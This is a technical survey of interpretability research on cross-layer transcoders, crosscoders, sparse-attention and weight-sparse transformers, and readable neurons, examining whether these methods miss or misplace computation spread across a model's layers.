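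The tanh may be part of the reason. If the constant is 1, the penalty for the nine-layer feature rises from tanh 3 to tanh 9, an increase of only half a percent. If the constant is 0.1, it rises from 0.29 to 0.72, compared with 0.90 for nine separate features. Adding up the lengths can therefore discourage shortcuts only if the tanh is not already close to its maximum.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers, but it could not jump from the beginning of the model to the end.

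### Evidence from language models

If the same incentive affects CLTs trained on language models, they should move computation from later layers into early features. Lange and colleagues call this depth collapse. They looked for it by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer, of which about 12 to 15 were active at once. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which the team also trained jointly, had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect differences between the layers' activations.

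The smaller number of late features could have a harmless cause, however. A CLT also has fewer late features when it merges a chain of repeated ones, like the Copenhagen features, into a single early feature. As the study acknowledges, a feature that really lasts from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

The imbalance was also milder in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Their method allows 360 active features per token across the whole model, and training determines how many each layer gets. Layer 16 got the most, 14.4, and the last layer got the fewest, 0.9. The middle layers were also the hardest to reconstruct when every layer had ten active features.

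Early layers still received more features than this difficulty would suggest. Layer 3 had 13.8 features, although ten per layer had left only about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with the lightly penalized decoders that Lange and colleagues described. In the same study, a CLT that used the more common JumpReLU method also peaked at layer 16, so features don't always concentrate in layer 0.

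The method may itself favor features that write to many layers, because it ranks features by their strength multiplied by the length of their joined decoder vectors. At strength 1, a feature that writes one unit to each of nine layers scores 3 and outranks a feature that writes two units to a single layer, which scores 2.

CLT features write mostly to later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined two openly available CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Features that did not closely match a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder length in layers after the one they read. This is less striking for early features, because a feature that reads at the first of 16 layers and writes equally to all 16 would have more than 90% of its decoder length in later layers.

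Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, including memorized texts, prompts written for the experiment, and sentences from the internet. For each layer, they calculated what share of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from features up to that layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose fairly steadily with depth, but with a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1. The two dictionaries came from different groups, so other differences in training could also explain part of the difference.

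The most detailed example is the MIT license, a standard text that lets people reuse software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the graph had two important groups of features near the end. One raised the scores of all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and the other raised the scores of present-tense verbs. Together they made "sell" almost certain.

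The second group of features was also active outside the license. The team had a language model write 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that did not. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Suppressing the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and it caused the same kind of change in a license the team had made up.

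The team found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. The CLT's graph linked the features for "sell" mainly to features in the first two layers that either identified particular tokens or were active on almost any text. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the license. The per-layer graph suggests instead that the model uses general knowledge of grammar, with a small correction for the memorized text. We would expect different behavior on an unfamiliar license depending on which account is right.

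The steering results favor the per-layer account, since suppressing the verb features changes the prediction in the license itself. But nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the study acknowledges that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A commenter suggested that the CLT might just have missed one feature in this case. Lange answered that this was the point, because the sparsity loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and said the team was working on more examples. Lange also mentioned that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. This finding is unexplained and goes against the simplest version of the theory, under which those sequences should be the easiest to handle with a lookup table.

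### Breaking the hand-off between layers

To distinguish cross-layer superposition from a multi-step circuit, Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between two layers. The second layer would read the residual stream without the relevant part of the first layer's output, while the rest of the model would still receive both layers' outputs. The behavior should persist if the layers each compute part of the same step, because neither depends on the other's output, but it should break if the second layer transforms a result from the first.

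In the XOR network, this means hiding *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* from the second layer. Its neuron then computes ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input, so the network outputs 0 even when the expression is true. In the earlier example of units in layers 5 and 6 that jointly identify a recipe, cutting the connection would change nothing.

This differs from deleting the first layer's output altogether, which also removes that layer's own contribution to the final result. In the earlier example in which layers 4 to 7 each add one unit of a feature, the two tests would give these final strengths:

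| Change to the network | Each layer detects the feature itself | Layers 5 to 7 amplify layer 4's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Delete layer 4's contribution | 3 | 0 |
| Hide it only from layers 5 to 7 | 4 | 1 |

Amplification and multi-step circuits both depend on the hand-off, so cutting it doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, the study suggests comparing the directions that the two layers write. It treats nearly perpendicular directions as clear evidence that the second layer has transformed an intermediate result into something new. This may be too confident, because Lindsey and colleagues had found features whose directions in an MLP layer's input and output were quite different, even though the layer seemed only to pass them on.

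In a language model, the main difficulty is knowing what to hide. If researchers remove too little, the second layer can still read the intermediate result from another direction. If they remove too much, they disrupt unrelated computations. Calvo González and colleagues performed a crude version of the test when they ran pairs of Llama 2 layers side by side, which cut every connection between the two layers in each pair. Loss rose, but the increase did not show which features had depended on those connections. Later components might also compensate for the cut, as attention heads did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

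The usual checks on CLTs are easier to run but can miss skipped steps. The completeness and replacement scores measure only how much the reconstruction errors leave unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues improved these scores by dividing active features among layers more flexibly, but the lookup table in the XOR network would score perfectly because it makes no reconstruction errors.

Matching the model's behavior is no better a test of which dictionary is faithful. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an image model with either a CLT or per-layer transcoders, the two performed very similarly.

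Changing features in the original model is a stronger check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a model that uses a feature for Texas to name the state's capital, Austin. When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An attribution graph primarily explains the CLT, but the new answer came from the original model, so the test is partly independent of the CLT. If the CLT misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear.

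The XOR network shows why this independence is only partial. If someone deletes what one of the four true-case features writes, the CLT predicts that the expression will become false. In the original network it does, because the second layer can no longer read *e* and *g*, for example. The test succeeds even though the CLT describes the wrong mechanism. An investigator would have to hide *e* from the second layer to expose the error. The CLT predicts that this has no effect on *i*, but in the real network *i* falls from 1 to 0.

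*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that deleting a single CLT feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. A feature whose deletion has no effect could still be part of the circuit if other features can compensate for its loss.

### Features that write to many layers but depend on few

Crosscoders describe what layers contain rather than how the model computes it, so they can't skip a step the way a CLT can. But they can still misrepresent how many layers a feature involves. In May 2026, Demou and colleagues introduced coherence, a measure equal to the sum of a feature's dependence on each layer divided by its largest dependence on any one layer. For a crosscoder that covers eight layers, coherence ranges from 1, if the feature depends on only one layer, to 8, if it depends equally on all of them.

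One version, norm coherence, uses the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, which show where the feature writes. The other, functional coherence, shows where the feature's activation comes from. To calculate it, the team zeroed each layer's activations in turn in the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in the feature's strength.

For example, suppose a feature has decoder vectors of equal length in all eight layers, so its norm coherence is 8. Zeroing one layer changes the feature's strength by 80%, zeroing another changes it by 40%, and zeroing either of two others changes it by 20%. Zeroing any of the remaining four has no effect. The changes add up to 160%, and dividing by the largest, 80%, gives a functional coherence of 2.

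Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight neighboring layers in the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was more than 7, but the average functional coherence was about 2. The even decoder lengths that earlier studies reported were therefore a poor guide to which layers a feature depends on.

This does not mean that the model computes most features in one or two layers. If a feature persists through all eight layers, the decoder has to write it in every layer, but the encoder needs to read it only once. This is also true if four layers compute the feature together, because the residual stream after the fourth layer contains the sum of their contributions. A crosscoder could read the finished feature there and have a functional coherence of 1.

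The calculation may also understate coherence. It divides each change by the feature's original strength plus a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸. If a feature is inactive and zeroing a layer gives it a strength of 1, the relative change is 100 million. The published formula averages over all inputs and doesn't exclude such cases. Even one such case among the team's 10 million tokens would add 10 to that layer's average, which could make the feature seem to depend almost entirely on that layer.

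Demou and colleagues see low functional coherence as a failure of the crosscoder and trace it to two causes. The crosscoder's weights for each layer are independent, so nothing encourages a feature to have related directions in different layers. Training also doesn't penalize a feature for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both.

First, it builds the weights from shared factors. The encoder weight for coordinate *j* of the activation vector, feature *i* and layer *l* is

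*E*ⱼᵢₗ = Tr(*A*ⱼ*B*ᵢ*C*ₗ),

where *A*ⱼ, *B*ᵢ and *C*ₗ are small matrices and the trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. All features use the same matrix for a given layer. For Pythia-410M, each layer's matrix has 27 × 7 = 189 entries, so the parts that differ between the eight layers contain only 1,512 numbers. An ordinary crosscoder has about 134 million encoder weights, and each layer has its own share of them. The fmxcoder has about as many weights in total, but most belong to individual features rather than to layers. The decoder has the same structure.

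The second change is random layer masking. During training, each layer has a 5% chance of being hidden from the encoder at each token, so at least one layer is hidden for about a third of tokens. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers.

To test how useful the features were, the team selected the single feature that best identified each class in six text classification tasks, on subjects such as languages, professions and news topics. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that a feature finds with the share of its detections that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

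| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Crosscoder | Shared factors only | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Shared factors also reduced the crosscoder's squared error by roughly 30–50%, although on Gemma 2 2B it was still higher than that of per-layer SAEs. A language model then judged whether each feature represented a concept or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. Out of 16,384 features, between 128 and 405 represented a clear concept in the ordinary crosscoders, compared with 1,195 to 3,319 in the fmxcoders with masking. The number of surface features also rose in three of the four models.

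### Whether masking finds spread features or creates them

With shared factors alone, functional coherence in Pythia-410M stayed at about 2. Adding 5% masking roughly doubled it. Masking did not have this effect on an ordinary crosscoder. The team attributes this to the ordinary crosscoder's independent weights, which masking adjusts only in the layers a feature already uses, while shared factors let a change in one layer affect the others.

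Masking favors an encoder that reads a feature from many layers, even if a single layer wrote the feature and the others left it unchanged. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in all eight layers, and ignore thresholds. If the encoder reads it from one layer, masking removes it completely 5% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.05. If the encoder takes an eighth of the feature from each layer, hiding one layer removes only an eighth, and the average squared error is about 0.008.

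The test also closely resembles the training, because functional coherence measures what happens when a layer's activations are missing, and masking trains the fmxcoder to work without some layers. A higher score shows that masking changed how the dictionary represents the model's activations, but it is not evidence that the features it learned were already spread across layers.

Masking could still help find features with evidence scattered over several layers. In the earlier example of 64 noisy neurons in 16 layers, an encoder that combined all the layers would be much more accurate than one that read a single layer. But combining layers should also reduce the error when no layer is missing, so ordinary training would already encourage it. In these experiments, masking slightly increased the reconstruction error on three of the four models and left it about the same on Pythia-410M. It also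 lowered the F1 score by 5 to 9 points on all four.

It is harder to tell which change produced the gain in meaningful features. In Gemma 2 2B, the features with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities and another for verbs such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", while those with the lowest responded to digits and closing brackets. This suggests that features that depend on more layers tend to be more abstract. But the language model rated only the ordinary crosscoder and the fmxcoder with both changes, so the shared factors could account for much of the gain.

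A network with known circuits would be a better test, especially if the dictionary read each MLP layer's output instead of the residual stream. When one layer computes a feature and the others do nothing with it, only that layer's output contains it, so functional coherence should stay close to 1 even with masking. Functional coherence should be closer to 2 in the small network that Braun and colleagues trained, where two layers share each function. Demou and colleagues list a joint dictionary for attention and MLP outputs among the extensions they have not tested.

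## Late 2025 and 2026: models trained to be sparse in every layer

Crosscoders and transcoders describe models that are already trained. In late 2025, two teams instead trained models so that most of their attention connections or most of their weights were zero. Simple tasks then depended on far fewer parts of the model. But neither team compared how many layers a task used in sparse and dense models, so the smaller circuits could still span as many layers as before, or more.

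### A penalty on attention connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two pretrained models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (originally titled *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*). They gave every head a gate for each pair of token positions. The gate from position *i* to position *j* is open with probability σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ), where *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are the vectors the head already uses to decide where to attend, and σ turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas softmax alone can only make an attention weight very small.

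The penalty is the expected number of open gates, added up over all layers. Training minimizes

Σₗ E|*A*ₗ| + λ(loss − τ),

where |*A*ₗ| is the number of open gates in layer *l* and τ is the highest acceptable loss. Training raises λ when the loss is above τ and lowers it when the loss is below. The model therefore keeps losing connections until it can't lose more without exceeding the target.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. In a 64-token text, each head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions, so GPT-2's 0.22% is about five connections per head. The target losses were 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Meeting the targets exactly would raise perplexity by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo.

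To find the circuit for a task, the team replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and ranked the heads by the effect on the answer. They then counted how many of the top heads were needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 of its 144 heads, while the original needed 61.

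On these tasks, penalizing individual connections simplified the attention part of the whole computation. The fall in connections is partly automatic, because a model with few connections can't have a circuit with many. The fall in heads is better evidence, because the sparse model still has all 144, although some are almost inactive. If the penalty had spread each task thinly over more heads, the number of heads used would have risen.

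The form of the penalty helps explain this. If two heads attend between the same two positions, the penalty counts both connections, so training favors using one head. It also counts each connection the same however much information it carries, which may encourage a model to pack more features into each head.

Some sharing between heads remained in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in late layers carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. All five read from the same position and write to the same position, in parallel. They could be redundant copies, or each could supply a different part of the answer. The count also comes from a cross-layer transcoder's graph, and Lange and colleagues showed that such graphs can omit intermediate steps.

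The penalty also did not apply to the MLP layers, which the further training could still change. Some of the computation could therefore have moved from heads into MLP layers, where a count of heads would not detect it. On two tasks, the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 shared only 40–50% of their most important heads, so training had reorganized the computation as well as trimming it. The overlap doesn't show whether the new heads were in different layers from the old ones.

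### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix (about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models). For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that could perform the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same loss.

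One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the matching quotation mark. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening quote and another records whether it is single or double. A single head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit spans most of the model's depth but uses only two layers, each of which completes a step that an investigator can interpret.

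The model could still do the task when the team held everything outside a circuit constant, but holding only the circuit's own nodes constant severely impaired it. The second result makes it unlikely that the model had a complete backup circuit elsewhere.

A circuit that counts nested brackets was less tidy. The team described a head in layer 2 as averaging the number of open brackets and a head in layer 4 as deciding whether the list is nested. To get this description, they left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. They warned that such simplification can hide superposition.

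Gao and colleagues therefore tested for cross-layer superposition directly. Layers 2 and 3 both wrote to the residual channel that stores nesting depth. Deleting layer 3's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. They concluded that the channel was unlikely to be in cross-layer superposition. One head in layer 3 seemed to repeat layer 2's computation, and another copied its result, so the overlap between the layers was a mixture of redundancy and amplification.

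The test is good at ruling out a code in which the two layers supply different information, like the units that jointly identify recipes. It is less effective at ruling out one in which each layer makes a noisy estimate of the same feature, because either estimate can replace the other with only a small loss in accuracy. The test also covers only one channel. In its more complex circuits, the team still found concepts "smeared across a number of nodes" that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

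*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so reading the weights one at a time wouldn't settle the question of superposition across layers and heads either.

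### When pruning makes a circuit look smaller

A search for the smallest circuit can find one that the model doesn't use. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search on the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting the right pronoun.

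One cause, normalization, could directly hide work that is spread over layers. Before the final prediction, normalization divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose 16 nodes in eight layers each add one unit in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to that direction and has length 30. The stream's length is √(16² + 30²) = 34, so the answer's share after normalization is 16/34, or 0.47. Now suppose a pruned circuit keeps two of these nodes, and pruning reduces the rest of the stream to length 3. The answer's share is then 2/√(2² + 3²), or 0.55, so the two nodes seem to account for the whole answer even though the model used 16.

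If the pruned circuit had to use the original divisor of 34, its share would be only 0.06. When Drori fixed the divisors, the circuits became much larger. They predicted behavior on unfamiliar prompts better than the earlier circuits did in a large model, but worse in a small one. A commenter suggested removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as parameter decomposition does, instead of removing everything outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on convenient cancellations.

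Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training. Nobody has yet shown whether the 16-fold difference would remain under a stricter pruning method.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, made a stricter comparison on image models, though these were trained densely and pruned afterwards. Zhang stopped normalization from amplifying the remaining nodes and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. The circuits for recognizing a class of image had about a third as many weights as the dense model's when 70% of the model's weights were pruned, and about a ninth as many when 90% were pruned. Removing weights everywhere would by itself shrink the circuits by roughly this much. The pruned models' circuits also had about 420 to 620 more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which had roughly 11,100.

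Training a model to be sparse from the start may well have a different effect from pruning it later. In Drori's replication, sparse models had smaller circuits, measured by node count, on two of three tasks, but that comparison didn't correct for normalization.

### Limits on layers and limits on paths

*Sparse Transformer* allows 8 active neurons in each MLP layer, and Gao and colleagues allow each weight matrix a fixed number of nonzero weights. Fixed limits on each layer can shift computation into other layers. The attention penalty sums connections over the whole model, so it neither encourages nor discourages that shift.

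Sparse connections also don't guarantee a small circuit. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that sparse weights naturally give sparse interactions if one treats the model's neurons and residual channels as its features. Sparse weights limit how many nodes each node affects directly, but if every node feeds four nodes in the next layer, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, paths from a single node through eight layers.

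A penalty can instead apply to whole paths. The gates that Draye and colleagues used come from Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, who were predicting how objects in a scene affect one another. They noticed that information can travel from one object to another through a third, even if no layer connects the two directly. To count all such routes, they multiply the layers' connection matrices:

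*P* = (*A*ᴸ + *I*) … (*A*² + *I*)(*A*¹ + *I*).

The matrix *A*ˡ has a 1 wherever layer *l* has an open connection, and the identity matrix *I* represents information that stays at its position. Each entry of *P* is the number of paths from one position to another. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes the resulting penalty as the total number of paths.

For example, suppose position B reads from A in each of the first four layers, and C reads from B in each of the next four. There are eight connections but 16 paths from A to C. Keeping only one connection at each stage leaves two connections and one path, which is a fourfold reduction in connections but a sixteenfold reduction in paths. A path penalty therefore depends on how the layers combine, unlike a penalty summed over layers.

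Even this doesn't address the original worry about MLP layers. If layers 5 and 6 each compute half of a feature at the same token position, the split involves no attention connection, so the number of paths doesn't change. A path also counts once, however many features it carries. Detecting features split across MLP layers would require a measure that includes neurons, and those neurons would need to be interpretable. Chen and Olah found neurons that had several meanings even when few were active.

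### Evidence about depth

*Sparse Transformer* is one of the few studies to show where every neuron in a circuit is. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's original probability for "eat". These neurons are spread over all five of the model's layers. The early ones respond to words and the idea of hunger, while those in the last three layers carry verbs forward and raise the score of "eat". On 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12.

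This spread could be a sequence of readable steps, but the neurons in the last three layers might also share one step or amplify each other. Without a dense model's circuit for comparison, it's also unclear whether the limit on active neurons affected the spread. The team released 35 models with different widths and limits, including dense ones, so others could make the comparison.

Two broader studies examined depth, but not circuits for language tasks. In deep language models, later layers often change the residual stream very little. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that sparsity makes these layers more useful, which suggests that a sparse model may use more of its layers for computation. In contrast, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) found that a strong sparsity penalty concentrated task-specific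 influence in the deepest part of the network, while earlier layers still served several tasks. The two results are compatible because a model could use all its layers more fully and still keep its task-specific parts together.

The circuits' locations are hard to compare directly because extraction doesn't give a unique answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer models to choose the next step of a proof. They compared the strongest groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero, counting groups in different layers as different. The overlap was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as chance. The same attention heads seemed to matter in both models, with an overlap of 0.67, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell to 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at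 random.

The table shows what each study of circuits could have detected.

| Study | What it counted | Would it reveal work that moved between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | Heads and connections per task | Only if the total changed |
| Gao and colleagues | Connections per task; one channel written by two layers | Only for that channel |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Neurons per prompt, with their layers | Yes, if compared with a dense model |
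| Zhang | Nodes per image class | Only if the total changed |
| Sheng and Fu | Overlap of connections grouped by layer | It could show a difference, but not whether work had spread |

### Measuring the spread of a whole circuit

A direct measurement would compare sparse and dense models with the same number of layers and about the same loss. Researchers would extract circuits that match each model equally well, include both attention heads and neurons, fix the normalization divisors, and repeat the extraction to see how much the result varies. They could then disable the circuit's parts in one layer at a time and divide the sum of the effects by the largest single effect, as Demou and colleagues did for crosscoder features.

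Suppose a dense model's circuit has 60 heads, and disabling its parts in four layers, one layer at a time, lowers the right answer's score by 6, 3, 2 and 1. The spread is the total effect divided by the largest, or 12/6 = 2. A sparse model's circuit might have only 12 heads, one in each of 12 layers, each with an effect of 1. Its spread would be 12, even though it has a fifth as many heads.

A larger spread could mean that the layers shared a step, or that the sparse model divided the task into more steps, each complete in one layer. Hiding each layer's output from the next, as Lange and colleagues proposed, would help to tell these two cases apart. If the model still gave the right answer, researchers would need to rule out redundancy and check whether the same parts also serve other tasks.

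The sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 would be convenient for a first count of layers per task. Both have 12 layers, their losses are nearly equal, and Draye and colleagues have already ranked the heads in both, so the count would require no new training.

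## October and November 2026: reading neurons one at a time

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in a fellowship program at Anthropic argued that most neurons in ordinary language models are already readable, without sparse training to make them so. If so, investigators could study the model's own parts and avoid the errors that a dictionary introduces. But every neuron belongs to a single layer, so someone reading neurons one at a time could easily miss a computation spread across several layers.

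### The case that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence included a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The two researchers assumed that later neurons read the car feature back out of those neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does so, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

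Another well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have a separate neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should instead have mixed more unrelated things.

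Evidence from AlexNet, another early image model, suggests the opposite. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata's argument about architecture might explain the conflicting evidence, since AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1.

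For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so it can have either sign. A negative activation makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual vector. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

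The percentage depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough guide and acknowledges that it also changes with the threshold for weak activations.

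### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had already traced circuits through individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. They instead used the activations before that matrix, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

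They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations. They then checked two things:

- Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains when only the circuit is working normally. A perfect circuit scores 1.
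- Completeness is the share that remains when everything except the circuit is working normally. A perfect circuit scores 0.

The remaining gap with SAEs came from how researchers estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a gradient over several steps between two prompts, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead froze the attention patterns and normalization divisors, as in an attribution graph, and also froze the gates, so they needed only one gradient. With this method, called RelP, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures. The researchers count a neuron separately at every token position, and the whole model has about 459,000 neurons.

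Completeness matters because Drori found that normalization can make a small pruned circuit look sufficient when it isn't. Removing such a circuit from the full model should leave much of the behavior intact, but removing the 200 neurons left almost none. But the attention heads kept running, so the count doesn't include their part of the task.

The team also repeated an experiment from the work on cross-layer transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the answer by changing those neurons. The circuit therefore has a readable intermediate result. The neurons are the model's own, so training a dictionary could not have created or removed that step, although the method for ranking neurons could have missed others.

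### Switching off the weakest activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An additional shared expert processes every token.

The chosen experts in a layer together have 4,096 neurons. At every token, the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. The softmax linear units described earlier packed many features into small activations. This result suggests that the expert neurons in Qwen don't depend much on such packing for ordinary text.

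A small average increase can still hide a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose the original loss was 2 per token, which makes a 2.9% rise 0.058. If the increase came entirely from 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would assign the correct answers there about 1/330 of their former probability. A rare computation could therefore depend entirely on weak activations even though the average loss rose by only 2.9%.

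To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. However, the researchers consider some neurons truly polysemantic.

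They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in words. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model estimated the neuron's activation at each token from the description. Using these estimates in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, in passages where the neuron was strongly active.
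- A model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text, and a passage about Colorado looks very different from most other passages. The second is stricter because it tests whether a description preserves what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. All of these tests concern one neuron at a time. When a feature is spread over 64 neurons, each one with a good description would pass, even if nobody had noticed what the 64 do together.

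### Reading a neuron by what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) consider what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They test three long-standing objections to studying neurons: that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and that models spread facts over many neurons.

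The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common as inputs, but the neuron raises the score of "John" in both cases. It does this through negative activations, so the relevant vector is the opposite of the one in its weights. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John.

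In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines whether and how strongly the neuron writes, while its weights determine what it writes.

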